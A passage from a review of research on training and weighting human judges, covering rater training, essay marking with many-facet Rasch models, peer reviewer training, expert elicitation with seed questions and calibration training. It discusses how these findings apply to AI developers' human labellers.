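Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to accuracy training, error training, both or neither, and had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training raised accuracy and reduced leniency. Error training reduced halo but affected neither leniency nor accuracy. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* also concludes from earlier studies that error training has virtually no effect on accuracy. The evidence is mixed on whether error training does harm, but none of it shows that the training improves accuracy.

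Gorman's tapes illustrate how warning raters about halo can make their scores less accurate. The experts gave the stronger manager between 3.5 and 4.0 on all five dimensions. A rater who has just learned that similar scores are a sign of halo might suspect his own and change some that were right, even though he has learned nothing new about the manager.

The same reasoning applies to labellers. Telling them not to favour long answers may make them choose short ones more often, even when the long answer is better. To correct the habit without overcorrecting, they would need to know when the long answer is better.

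It is less certain how much of the benefit comes from learning the experts' standard. *Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, points out that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy to show an improvement. In that experiment, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Gorman's control group made no practice ratings, so some of the difference between his groups may come from the trained group having already used the scale once.

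### Closer to the experts or closer to each other

The main objection to this research is that it measures accuracy as agreement with the experts who wrote the answer key. If those experts overrate confident managers, successful training will teach raters to do the same, and measured accuracy will rise. People can evidently learn a questionable standard, since labellers in the grid world learned a rule they often disagreed with. In Gorman's study, the same three experts provided the scores for both the practice tape and the test.

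Gorman reports each group's average on each of the 20 scores (four managers on five dimensions). The trained group's averages were 0.31 points away from the experts' scores, and the control group's were 0.30 points away. The typical trained rater was still closer to the experts than the typical control rater, mainly because trained raters differed less from one another. Their scores had a typical standard deviation of 0.70, compared with 1.02 in the control group.

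For a developer, less scatter is valuable if each output gets only one label. But if many people label each output and the developer averages their scores, the scatter mostly cancels out anyway, and by this measure the training would have gained almost nothing.

Trained raters were better at telling the stronger woman from the weaker one. On average across the five dimensions, the experts gave the two women 3.82 and 2.88, the trained group gave them 3.76 and 3.03, and the control group gave them 3.35 and 3.24. Averaging the scores of more untrained raters would not have produced a gap as large as the trained group's.

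Training did not remove other disagreements with the experts, and it made one worse. On confrontation, the experts gave the weaker woman 2.5, while the control group gave her 3.46 and the trained group 3.35. On sensitivity, the experts gave the weaker man a respectable 3.5 and the control group gave him 3.69, but the trained group gave him 2.80. Perhaps the trained raters had become quicker to recognise a poor performance and then marked him down for everything, which would be the halo effect again.

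One reply to the objection is that the key can come from outside the training. Gorman's trainees had not seen the test tapes, so they could not have memorised the scores. Each expert had also rated the tapes alone before the group discussed them. These precautions show that trainees learned a standard they could apply to new people, but not that the standard was right.

A larger panel makes an eccentric key less likely. Borman had 14 experts rate videotapes of people working in two jobs, and their median intraclass correlation was 0.97. He treated this agreement as indirect evidence that the scores were valid. It is good evidence that the key didn't depend on one expert's taste, but experts who learned the same theory of good management could all repeat its mistakes.

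A stronger reply needs a measure that the experts did not produce. Gorman cites a 2002 study by Schleicher and colleagues, with 122 assessors and 58 people being assessed. Frame-of-reference training improved agreement, accuracy and criterion-related validity, which is how well ratings match a separate measure such as later job performance. Agreement with a faulty key would not by itself improve this validity. The reply is weaker if the separate measure is a supervisor's rating, because the supervisor may have the same biases as the experts.

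The objection does not apply when the key consists of facts. Cronbach describes a study by Lorge and Diamond in which people estimated what share of test-takers would pass each item in an ability test. The best judges' estimates correlated with the actual pass rates at 0.73 and the poorest judges' at 0.56. After the judges learned the difficulty of a few items, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.73. This information nearly closed the gap between the two groups, although the gap would have narrowed somewhat anyway if the researchers had picked the groups by their first scores.

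### Two weeks later and in real workplaces

In *Retention of Assessment Center Rater Training*, Gorman and Rentsch (2016) trained people for 45 minutes and tested them again after two weeks in which they had not used what they learned. The training still had positive effects on both their ratings and their ideas about performance. This is encouraging for such a short session, but many labelling projects last longer than two weeks, so a developer would have to keep checking the raters.

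Employers may value a common standard, even a somewhat arbitrary one that nobody can prove right, because it removes unfair differences between managers' ratings. ICMA, an association of local-government managers, describes a city of 50,000 people near Chicago that trained its managers on pre-scored examples. Employees tend to suspect that colleagues under a more generous boss get higher ratings for the same work, and if pay depends on ratings, the dispute can end in court.

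Training can also fail with experienced professionals. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar, a researcher at the University of Manitoba, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training. The surgeons used four tools to assess trainees who were stitching and tying knots. Maniar reports no significant effect of the training on the tools.

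The surgeons may have had less to learn than undergraduates, since they presumably already knew what a good knot looks like. The trial was also small. If it had measured each surgeon's accuracy separately, it would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Woehr and Huffcutt's average, and about a 30% chance of detecting an effect half that size. The trial is therefore weak evidence that training doesn't work on professionals, but it is a reason not to assume that results from students apply to them.

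### Jobs and dimensions that nobody taught

None of these studies trained raters on one job or set of dimensions and then tested them on another. Gorman's trainees rated new managers, but in the same exercise and on the five dimensions they had learned. A field study, *Frame-of-reference training effectiveness* (2010), measured "near transfer" (the term on its title page) by whether trainees gained a professional certification. Certification shows that trainees learned enough to qualify, but not that they could judge a different kind of work.

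Borman's study comes closest, although it measured the consistency of people's accuracy, not the effect of training. He had 146 college students rate people in two jobs, and their accuracy in rating one job correlated at 0.46 with their accuracy in rating the other. Some people do seem to be better judges in general, but Borman concluded that the ability may be partly specific to the situation. A developer who hired the best raters from one task would often find them less accurate than expected on the next. Leniency didn't carry over at all, so adjusting a rater's scores for her leniency on one task would not reliably correct them on another.

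There is some reason to expect training to carry over poorly too. According to Gorman and Rentsch, training works by replacing raters' previous theory of performance with the one taught in the course. A theory of how managers should treat subordinates is little help in judging a legal argument or a piece of code. On the other hand, trainees might learn habits that are useful elsewhere, such as writing down what they observed before deciding on a score. In other kinds of skill training, according to Gorman, college students whose understanding was closer to an expert's were better at transferring what they had learned.

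Researchers could test this with the tapes they already have, for example by leaving sensitivity out of the training and then comparing trained and untrained raters' sensitivity scores with the experts'. In Gorman's experiment, trained raters were further from the experts than untrained ones on the weaker man's sensitivity, even though their training had covered sensitivity. Without that training, their impression of his other weaknesses might affect their sensitivity scores even more.

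## Essay markers and grant reviewers trained to a shared standard

Examination boards also train raters on consensus scores, but they keep checking the raters after training ends. *A Comparison of Newly-Trained and Experienced Raters on a Standardized Writing Assessment* (Attali, 2016) describes how large writing tests usually train raters. Trainees read the essay question, the scoring guide and benchmark essays that illustrate each mark, and discuss them with an expert. They then practise on essays that a committee has scored and annotated, and learn how their marks compare with the committee's.

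Markers have to pass a qualifying test before they can mark live scripts. On a six-point scale, they might have to match the committee exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and miss by more than one point on no more than two. Among the experienced markers in Attali's study, 42% of marks were 4s and about 12% were 1s, 2s or 6s. At those rates, someone who gave every essay a 4 would match about 21 of 50 and miss by more than one point on about six, and so fail on both counts.

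Markers typically take a shorter test before every shift. Supervisors also re-mark some of their scripts, look into disagreements between two markers of the same script, and seed pre-scored scripts into the live work. Seeded scripts are good for detecting drift, a change in a marker's standard over time. A marker's average may fall during the week because she has become harsher or because she has received weaker essays. Weaker essays can't explain a fall in her marks for seeded scripts relative to the committee's marks for the same scripts.

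According to Attali, some boards train markers on one or a few essay questions and then expect them to mark answers to new ones. This requires much less transfer than moving from essays to something like computer code, because the scale and the kind of essay stay the same.

### Separating severity from inconsistency

Severity is a steady tendency to mark low, so adding the right fixed amount to a severe marker's marks will correct them. An inconsistent marker is harsh on one essay and generous on the next, which changes how she ranks the essays, so no fixed adjustment will help.

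The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes of the institute that runs a German test for foreign students, explains a statistical model that separates the two. Suppose marker $j$ scores student $n$ on criterion $i$, such as vocabulary. Then

$$\ln\frac{P_{nijk}}{P_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \beta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k.$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the student gets mark $k$ rather than the mark just below it. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the student's proficiency, $\beta_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\alpha_j$ the marker's severity and $\tau_k$ the difficulty of reaching mark $k$ from the one below. All of these are in units called logits. With a marker who is 1 logit more severe, the student's odds of getting the higher mark are lower by a factor of about 2.7.

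A computer estimates all these quantities together from the marks, but it can do so only if the markers' work overlaps. When two people give the same essay different marks, the difference can't come from the essay. In Eckes's example, 18 markers scored 307 essays, and each essay had two markers. One of the 18 also marked two essays from each of the other 17, which made everyone's severity comparable.

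To measure a marker's inconsistency, researchers compare each mark she gives with the mark that the model predicts. If $x$ is the actual mark, $e$ the predicted mark and $w$ the variance that the model predicts, they compute $(x-e)^2/w$ and average it over all her marks. The average should be about 1. By a common rule of thumb, values from 0.5 to 1.5 are acceptable, and a marker above that range is too erratic. A low value means that her marks vary less than the model predicts. She may be avoiding the ends of the scale or, if the board penalises disagreement, imitating her partner.

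The 18 markers were specialists in teaching German and had extensive training. All were acceptably consistent, with values between 0.75 and 1.39 on the version of this measure that gives less weight to isolated surprises. But the harshest and most lenient markers differed in severity by 4.64 logits, so the odds of getting the higher of two neighbouring marks were about 100 times greater with the most lenient marker. On the test's scale of 2 to 5, they differed by 1.23 points, or more than a whole level.

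One student, Examinee 111, got the two harshest markers. Their marks averaged 4.33, which the test rounds to level 4. The model estimated the student's proficiency at 5.38 logits and the markers' severities at 2.09 and 2.40, compared with 0 for an average marker. Subtracting the two markers' mean severity of 2.25 from the student's proficiency leaves 3.13 logits. Level 4 runs from −0.06 to 3.76 logits, so these markers would be expected to give a 4. With an average marker, the student would stay at 5.38, well into level 5. The adjusted score is 4.84, which rounds to 5.

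The usual agreement statistics would not have revealed the problem. Because the same two markers were similarly harsh, they gave identical levels to 60% of the essays they shared, the second-highest figure among the 14 pairs that Eckes lists. Their marks also correlated at 0.84.

The adjustment measures severity against the panel's average, so if the whole panel is too harsh, every adjusted score will be too low. Eckes suggests that benchmark scores can correct this, but then the result depends on the experts who set them. The basic model also treats a marker as equally severe towards everyone, although researchers can extend it to look for exceptions.

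Many essay-marking programmes don't make such adjustments. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, by the author of the software that Eckes used, counted about 500 serious uses of it in 2009, mostly in medicine. It explains that essay-marking programmes want markers to behave like scoring machines, and that administrators care little about correcting individual results if random variation is small. AI developers would need the adjustment only if different labellers gave numerical scores to different outputs, since a labeller's severity cancels out when they compare one output with another.

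### What training changes in markers

In *Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998), eight experienced and eight inexperienced markers scored overlapping sets from 60 English placement essays before and after training. According to Attali's summary, the inexperienced markers at first varied more in severity and scored less consistently. After training, the two groups were similar, and the 16 markers as a whole had improved in both respects. All the markers were trained, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

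The differences in severity didn't disappear, however. In an article on the same German test, Eckes lists the study among several that found marked differences in severity even after training. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics*, an article for teachers of English, reports that a 1994 study by the same researcher found no improvement in agreement between markers. It also quotes her view that training can't make raters duplicates of each other but can make them more self-consistent.

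Training therefore seems to improve self-consistency more dependably than severity. Experience may have a similar effect. Davis (2014) notes that essay markers tend to become more consistent with themselves with experience, but not necessarily with each other. His own study of speaking-test raters is a partial exception. Their severity and self-consistency were already good enough for live work before training, and training then raised their agreement.

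Differences in severity can also last. Eckes cites a study in which differences between groups of raters persisted for three years. Such differences are a problem for students, but statisticians can correct for them if they are stable. Drift, where a marker's severity changes over time, is harder to correct because an estimate made in March may be wrong by June. Drift can also be an improvement. Attali describes a study that followed 11 markers through months of live work, in which some novices began with unusual severity or poor consistency but lost these faults in later months.

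Boards can also tell markers how severe or inconsistent they have been, but there is little evidence here that this corrects them for good. Eckes concludes from three studies that individual feedback doesn't have "a sweeping effect", and Attali calls the results of longer-term research mixed. Eckes quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommends training markers to be consistent with themselves and using statistical adjustment for the remaining differences in severity.

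Attali's own experiment suggests the opposite. He recruited 48 people without substantial grading experience through an online marketplace. They scored 20 essays and learned the correct mark after each one, which took 32 minutes on average, including time to read the materials. The 20 essays also served as the qualifying test. Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays on the same question without feedback. Attali compared them with 16 experienced markers, who had each scored thousands of such essays.

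The new markers were more uniform in severity than the experienced ones. Differences in severity made up 5% of the variation in the new markers' marks, compared with 10% for the experienced group. But leftover noise made up 34% of the variation for the new markers and 27% for the experienced ones. Immediate feedback on every essay may be a good way to teach people where the boundaries between marks lie. The test also removed people whose marks were far from the correct ones, and the new markers finished within two days, which left little time for their marking to drift.

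The typical new marker's scores correlated at 0.77 with the correct marks, and the typical experienced marker's at 0.88. This comparison favours the experienced markers, because the correct marks were averages of their own scores. Attali therefore also used measures that neither group had helped to define. New and experienced markers predicted the students' scores on a test of reading and verbal reasoning about equally well, and the new markers' scores depended less on essay length. Such outside measures offer some protection against a faulty answer key, although a student who reads well may still write badly.

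Points earned during the practice session correlated at 0.73 with later accuracy among the 14 markers. In the grid-world experiment, practice scores did not predict who would follow the regret rule, so the usefulness of a qualifying test may depend on the task. Both samples were small. Attali had no group that marked without training, and he acknowledges that the successful markers may have learned nothing of value and already been good readers, though he thinks this is unlikely. In a 1961 study, 53 untrained readers scored 300 essays on a nine-point scale, and 94% of the essays received at least seven different marks. In Attali's study, no essay received more than three different marks from the new markers. But he had far fewer readers, a shorter scale and a qualifying test, all of which would reduce the range even if training did nothing.

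### Training people to review research

Essay markers at least have a committee that can agree on a mark, but grant reviewers have to judge research that nobody has done yet. If the funder rejects a proposal, the research may never happen. Even the results of funded projects only partly show whether the reviewers were right, because a good idea can fail.

Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, randomly assigned 75 professors of public health to watch an 11-minute training video or not. The video explained the nine-point scale of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), on which 1 is exceptional and 9 is poor. It warned that academics may treat the middle of the scale as a failing grade, when a 5 means a good proposal. Viewers were then given summaries of several proposals, asked which score each deserved and shown the answer.

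The professors then scored four descriptions, including one of a strong proposal with at least one moderate weakness. Trained professors chose the correct score 74% of the time, and untrained professors did so 35% of the time. The intraclass correlation was 0.89 with training and 0.61 without. Sattler and colleagues defined accuracy and consistency separately and measured both.

The accuracy figure measures only how well people remembered what the scores meant. Sattler and colleagues took the descriptions word for word from the NIH's definitions of its scores, which the video had just taught, and nobody read a proposal. A reviewer who knows that a 5 means "at least one moderate weakness" may still fail to notice the weakness. The result is still worth knowing, because the 46 professors with experience of reviewing had served on 19 panels on average and were no more accurate than the novices.

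The gain in consistency is also uncertain. With only four descriptions, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 0.71 to 0.99 with training and 0.32 to 0.96 without. Sattler and colleagues call their results a best case and cite intraclass correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 from studies of complete proposals. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, rates the video's effect on agreement as very uncertain in its 2023 review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*

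### Planted errors

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published medical trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Because they knew where these errors were, they could measure reviewers' accuracy on realistic material, even though no answer key exists for a paper's overall merit.

A trial randomly assigned 609 reviewers from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, to a full-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. Everyone reviewed one paper beforehand. Those who stayed in the trial reviewed a second paper two to three months after the training and a third about six months after that.

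| Major errors found, out of nine | No training | Workshop | Self-taught package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper | 2.13 | 2.96 | 3.14 |
| Third paper | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.37 |

Training helped reviewers find nearly one more of the major errors in the second paper, but even the best group missed almost two-thirds of them. Editors who rated the reviews saw little improvement. On a five-point scale, the self-taught group scored 0.29 higher than the control group, less than the 0.4 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor. Over 80% of those asked in each trained group had expected their reviews to get better, so people's own impressions of a course are a poor guide to its value.

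Schroter and colleagues report that the benefit was no longer apparent on the third paper. The trained reviewers found slightly more errors than before, but the control group improved more, which narrowed the gap. The control group may have improved through practice or because the third paper's errors were easier to find. The difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for first-paper scores and multiple comparisons. Cochrane appears to use the third paper's results, with the two trained groups combined, and estimates a gain of 0.55 errors (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). A small benefit may therefore have lasted, although Cochrane has low confidence in this evidence.

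Training also changed the recommendations. For the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. All the papers deserved rejection, so the higher rates are consistent with better judgment, but a reviewer who rejected every paper would have scored 100%. The difference between the self-taught and control groups was just as large on the third paper, where the evidence for better error-finding was weaker. Training may therefore have made reviewers harsher as well as better at finding errors. To tell these effects apart, the researchers would have needed to include some sound papers and count how often reviewers criticised things that were right.

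Cochrane found ten randomised trials of reviewer training and concludes that such training may lead to little or no improvement. In one trial, individual feedback on scoring had little or no effect on agreement among 41 grant reviewers. Most of the trials were small, and Cochrane doubts whether they measured the quality of reviews properly. The trials provide weak support for short courses and little evidence about longer training. Schroter and colleagues mention earlier observational research in which people with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews, but better reviewers may have been more likely to seek the training.

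### Choosing between pairs instead

Comparative judgment avoids differences in markers' severity by dropping the scale. Markers see two essays and choose the better one, usually with little or no training. A statistical model such as Bradley–Terry then converts many such choices into a score for each essay, much as developers fit a reward model to labellers' preferences.

Researchers usually report the method's reliability as the share of the variance in the fitted scores that doesn't come from estimation error:

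$$R = \frac{\text{variance of fitted scores} - \text{error variance}}{\text{variance of fitted scores}}.$$

Reliability depends largely on the number of comparisons per essay. If each essay is compared with $n$ others of equal quality whose scores are known, the error variance is about $4/n$. Suppose that the essays' true scores have a variance of 1, so that an essay one standard deviation above average is preferred to an average essay 73% of the time. With 10 comparisons per essay, the error variance is 0.4 and the reliability is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. Reaching 0.90 takes 36 comparisons per essay. In practice it would take more, because the essays being compared often differ in quality and their scores are uncertain.

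High reliability therefore takes a lot of marking. Comparing each of 1,000 essays 10 times means 5,000 pairs, or 10,000 readings if markers read both essays every time. Having two people mark every essay takes 2,000 readings. Adaptive versions of the method try to reduce the work by pairing essays that have done about equally well so far, because those comparisons are more informative.

Critics object that adaptive pairing inflates the reliability figure. Suppose that markers choose by tossing a coin, and that after the first round the computer compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers. No first-round loser can then beat a first-round winner, so the computer will place the winners as far above the losers as its settings allow, and the formula will count much of this gap as a real difference between essays. Actual programs mix the essays more than this, so the inflation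 should be smaller. A safer check is to give the same essays to two separate panels and correlate their results, which would produce a correlation close to zero for the coin-tossers.

This reliability also can't be fairly compared with some figures for ordinary marking. Attali cites a study that estimated the reliability of a two-essay test at 0.59 with one marker per essay and 0.70 with two. Those figures depend partly on how consistently students perform from one essay to another. A figure from comparative judgment of one set of scripts leaves out this variation, so it will tend to be higher.

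Comparative judgment does not correct biases that markers share, such as a preference for long essays. Planted errors could help. If researchers insert a mistake into a copy of an essay and pair it with the original, they know which is better without scoring either. This would test whether markers notice that kind of mistake, though the mistakes researchers think of inserting may be easier to find than those writers make.

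## Experts and forecasters tested on questions with known answers

Researchers who plant errors in a paper can score its reviewers because they know where the errors are. Risk analysts use a similar method when they need a number that nobody can measure yet, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. They ask experts to estimate that number, along with other quantities in the same field whose true values the analysts know or will soon learn. The better an expert does on the checkable questions, the more weight the analysts give her other answers.

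Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed this procedure, the classical model, in 1988. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe how it works in a study of the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions about 2006, such as the weight of fish landed commercially and the amount people spent on sport fishing, before government agencies had published the figures. They also answered 41 target questions. Some asked for predictions for 2025, and others asked what the figures would have been if ships had never brought invasive species into the lakes, which nobody can ever observe.

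### How the model scores and weights experts

For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. Her numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. If $N$ is the number of seed questions, $p_i$ the probability that belongs to interval $i$, and $s_i$ the share of true values that actually fell there, then the mismatch is

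$$D = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose percentages were exactly right would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate this probability with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the true values fell about where the expert said they would, and a score near 0 means her percentages are very unlikely to be right.

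An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. The information score therefore rewards narrow ones. If $r_i$ is the share of the plausible range that interval $i$ covers, and the analysts treat all values in that range alike, the score for one question is

$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}.$$

Analysts average this over the seed questions. The true values don't affect it, so an expert can be very informative and wrong.

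An expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score times her information score, but is zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. Cooke needs the cut-off so that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe. Analysts usually try several cut-offs and keep the one that makes the combined answers score best on the seed questions.

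### An example with three experts

Suppose the seed questions ask for ten percentages, and the true values are 12, 27, 36, 43, 48, 52, 55, 58, 66 and 74. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three experts give 50 as their middle number every time and differ only in how wide their ranges are. The plausible range is 0 to 100.

| Expert | 90% range | True values outside it | Calibration score | Information score | Product |
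|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 to 80 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Ben | 30 to 70 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Carla | 40 to 60 | 5 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.02 |

Only one true value in ten should fall outside a 90% range. Five of the ten fell outside Carla's ranges, and an expert whose percentages were right would do that badly only 1.4% of the time. Ben also missed more than he should have, but ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck, and his ranges are much narrower than Ana's. He therefore gets slightly more weight than she does.

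With a cut-off of 0.05, Ana gets 47% of the weight, Ben 53% and Carla none. Without a cut-off, Carla would get 5%. Suppose the target question is whether a pollutant will exceed a safety limit, and the experts put the chance at 10%, 20% and 60% respectively. A simple average gives 30%, while the weighted average with the cut-off gives 15%.

Many real experts do as badly as Carla. Across 33 commissioned studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of about 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In the Great Lakes study, scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45, although all nine experts had strong credentials. Reputation doesn't seem to predict performance either. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance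 on the questions.

### Held-out questions

The simple average of the nine Great Lakes experts' estimates had a calibration score of 0.044, while the weighted combination, which used only two of the experts, scored 0.93. But the analysts had chosen the weights using the same 13 questions, so the high score doesn't show that the weights would help on other questions.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split of the questions in each of the 33 studies. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, the weighted combination beat the simple average on the remaining 20% in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about once in 1,000 times.

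The weighted combination's advantage over the simple average was much smaller than the original scores suggested. Colson and Cooke scored each combination by multiplying its calibration by its information. The weighted combination's score was typically 3.4 times that of the simple average when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, but 1.4 times as high on held-out questions.

This smaller advantage came entirely from narrower ranges. On held-out questions, the weighted combination had about twice the information score of the simple average but only about 75% of its calibration score. Someone who mainly cares that the true value falls inside the stated range as often as promised could reasonably prefer the simple average. Colson and Cooke reply that the loss of calibration is small, since experts' calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude, while doubling the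 information is a large gain. They also cite an analysis of earlier studies by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the weighted combination's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the simple average's in 74% of 75 million held-out predictions. These predictions reuse answers from a few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be.

Colson and Cooke report less favourable results from critics. Robert Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded their analysis to 40.

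Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against weighting experts by performance. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and it has landed heads and tails equally often. If an analyst weights the experts by how well they predicted the tosses, they get equal weight, and their combined forecast gives the next toss a 50% chance of tails. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert has predicted the remaining tosses better and gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives the omitted tail a probability of only 32%. Leaving out a question removes evidence for the experts who answered it well, so the weighted forecast looks worse than it is.

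This is a good reply to the negative results. Holding out 20% of the questions should have a similar bias, so weighting's wins in 26 of 33 studies may understate its benefit. But Cooke invented the model, and he and Colson report that different researchers' programs give conflicting results on the same data, so independent replication would be valuable. Weighting also does worse than the simple average in some studies. In one on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, the weighted combination's overall score on held-out questions was less than half that of the simple average.

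### From seed questions to target questions

These tests show that people who do well on some seed questions tend to do well on others from the same study. Analysts rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they can rarely check directly whether the same people do better on those too. An expert in the Great Lakes study might do well on the seed questions because they know a lot about fishing statistics, but be wrong about what the lakes would be like without invasive species.

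Good seed questions have to come from close to the target domain. Colson and Cooke advise against general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice. Experts do no better on these than other people, and an expert's results on them don't predict how well she will do in her own field. A developer who used a trivia quiz to choose labellers for medical or scientific work would therefore learn little about them. Colson and Cooke list forthcoming reports, unpublished data and new analyses of existing data as sources of seed questions. For AI outputs, unpublished research results could serve the same purpose.

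The classical model selects and weights experts instead of training them. Cooke says that such a study doesn't aim to teach experts, and that whoever commissions one wants experts who don't need to learn from it. This approach may suit a developer who has many labellers and can do without most of them. But if nearly all of them are poorly calibrated, the developer may have to train them.

### Learning how confident to be

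Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes the usual way to practise it, which is to assign probabilities to factual statements, check the answers and look for patterns. Someone who finds that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% sure can start to say 65% when she feels that sure.

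Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments, with detailed feedback after each session. People improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks but not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

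The researchers retested 16 of the 24 trainees in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), between three months and a year after the training. The trainees answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people, and said how likely they were to be right. The researchers compared them with untrained people and with eight people who had studied calibration, including themselves. They left out one trained and one untrained person who seemed to have misread the instructions.

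| | Untrained (12 people) | Trained (15 people) | Calibration researchers (8 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus share correct | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Share of answers given with complete certainty | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Correct when completely certain | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Change in confidence when accuracy changes by 10 points | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

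The trained group was significantly better calibrated than both other groups, so the benefit may well have lasted for months. The calibration researchers knew that people tend to be overconfident and had apparently overcorrected. Without individual feedback, they could not tell how much they each needed to correct.

However, the trained group did not choose the correct answer more often than the untrained group. A labeller with this training would probably pick the same output as before, but would judge her chance of being wrong more realistically. The training would not help an algorithm that records only her choices.

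Calibration does help if developers also record labellers' confidence, as AISI suggests. If labellers make independent errors, and each one is right with a known probability $p$, the best way to combine their yes-or-no votes is to weight each vote by $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A vote with a 90% chance of being right gets a weight of 2.2, slightly more than the combined weight of five votes with a 60% chance. If a labeller says 90% but is right only 65% of the time, her vote should get a weight of 0.6, but a developer who relied on her stated confidence would give it more than three times that. Calibration training could correct this without making anyone better at judging the outputs.

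Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, separate calibration from discrimination, which is how well people can tell cases where something is true from cases where it isn't. A labeller who says 50% every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Stone and Opel found that feedback on people's own performance reduced overconfidence.

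### Questions of unknown difficulty

The last row of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's table matters most for questions without known answers. People should become less confident as questions get harder. When the trained group's accuracy fell by 10 points, their confidence fell by only about 3, no better than in the untrained group. They seem to have learned to lower their confidence by a fairly constant amount rather than to recognise which questions were hard.

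A constant correction works only when the new questions are about as difficult as the practice questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff point out that this was the case in their test, so the trained group may not have been better calibrated in general, and may just have been lucky to get a test that suited the correction they had learned. On the harder half of the questions, people again tended to be overconfident. A labeller who practised on easy code and then judged very difficult code would presumably have the same problem, and without ground truth she might never find out.

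*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* found that general calibration training did not improve people's judgments about petroleum engineering. The researchers attribute this to people not recognising that the skill applied to the new domain. If they are right, explicitly telling people to use the skill there might help. Such a reminder would not help much if the problem was instead the difficulty of the questions.

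Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, question whether calibration is the right goal when people don't learn the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of a recession next year, and expects 20 companies all to fail if it comes and all to survive if it doesn't. She should give each company a 70% chance of failing, but because either all or none will fail, her forecasts will look badly calibrated even if her reasoning was perfect. Kadane and Lichtenstein show that, without feedback on outcomes, a forecaster can expect to be well calibrated on a set of events she gives the same probability only if she considers the events independent. They conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

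Their argument is a good reason not to judge a rater by a set of closely related questions. It is a weaker objection to training on general knowledge, where one shared cause is unlikely to decide hundreds of answers. But it applies to many target domains. For example, a labeller who misunderstands how a piece of software works may misjudge every output that depends on it.

Changing the task can also reduce overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become too confident because they look for evidence for the answer they have already chosen. They asked people to list reasons for and against each answer before choosing one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff describe attempts to reduce overconfidence by changing the task as moderately successful. Listing reasons is attractive because labellers can do it while labelling, even when nobody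 knows the answer.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting avoids one weakness of the research on workplace raters and essay markers, in which a panel of experts decides the right answers. Forecasts are scored against events, such as an election result, that a trainer's opinions cannot affect.

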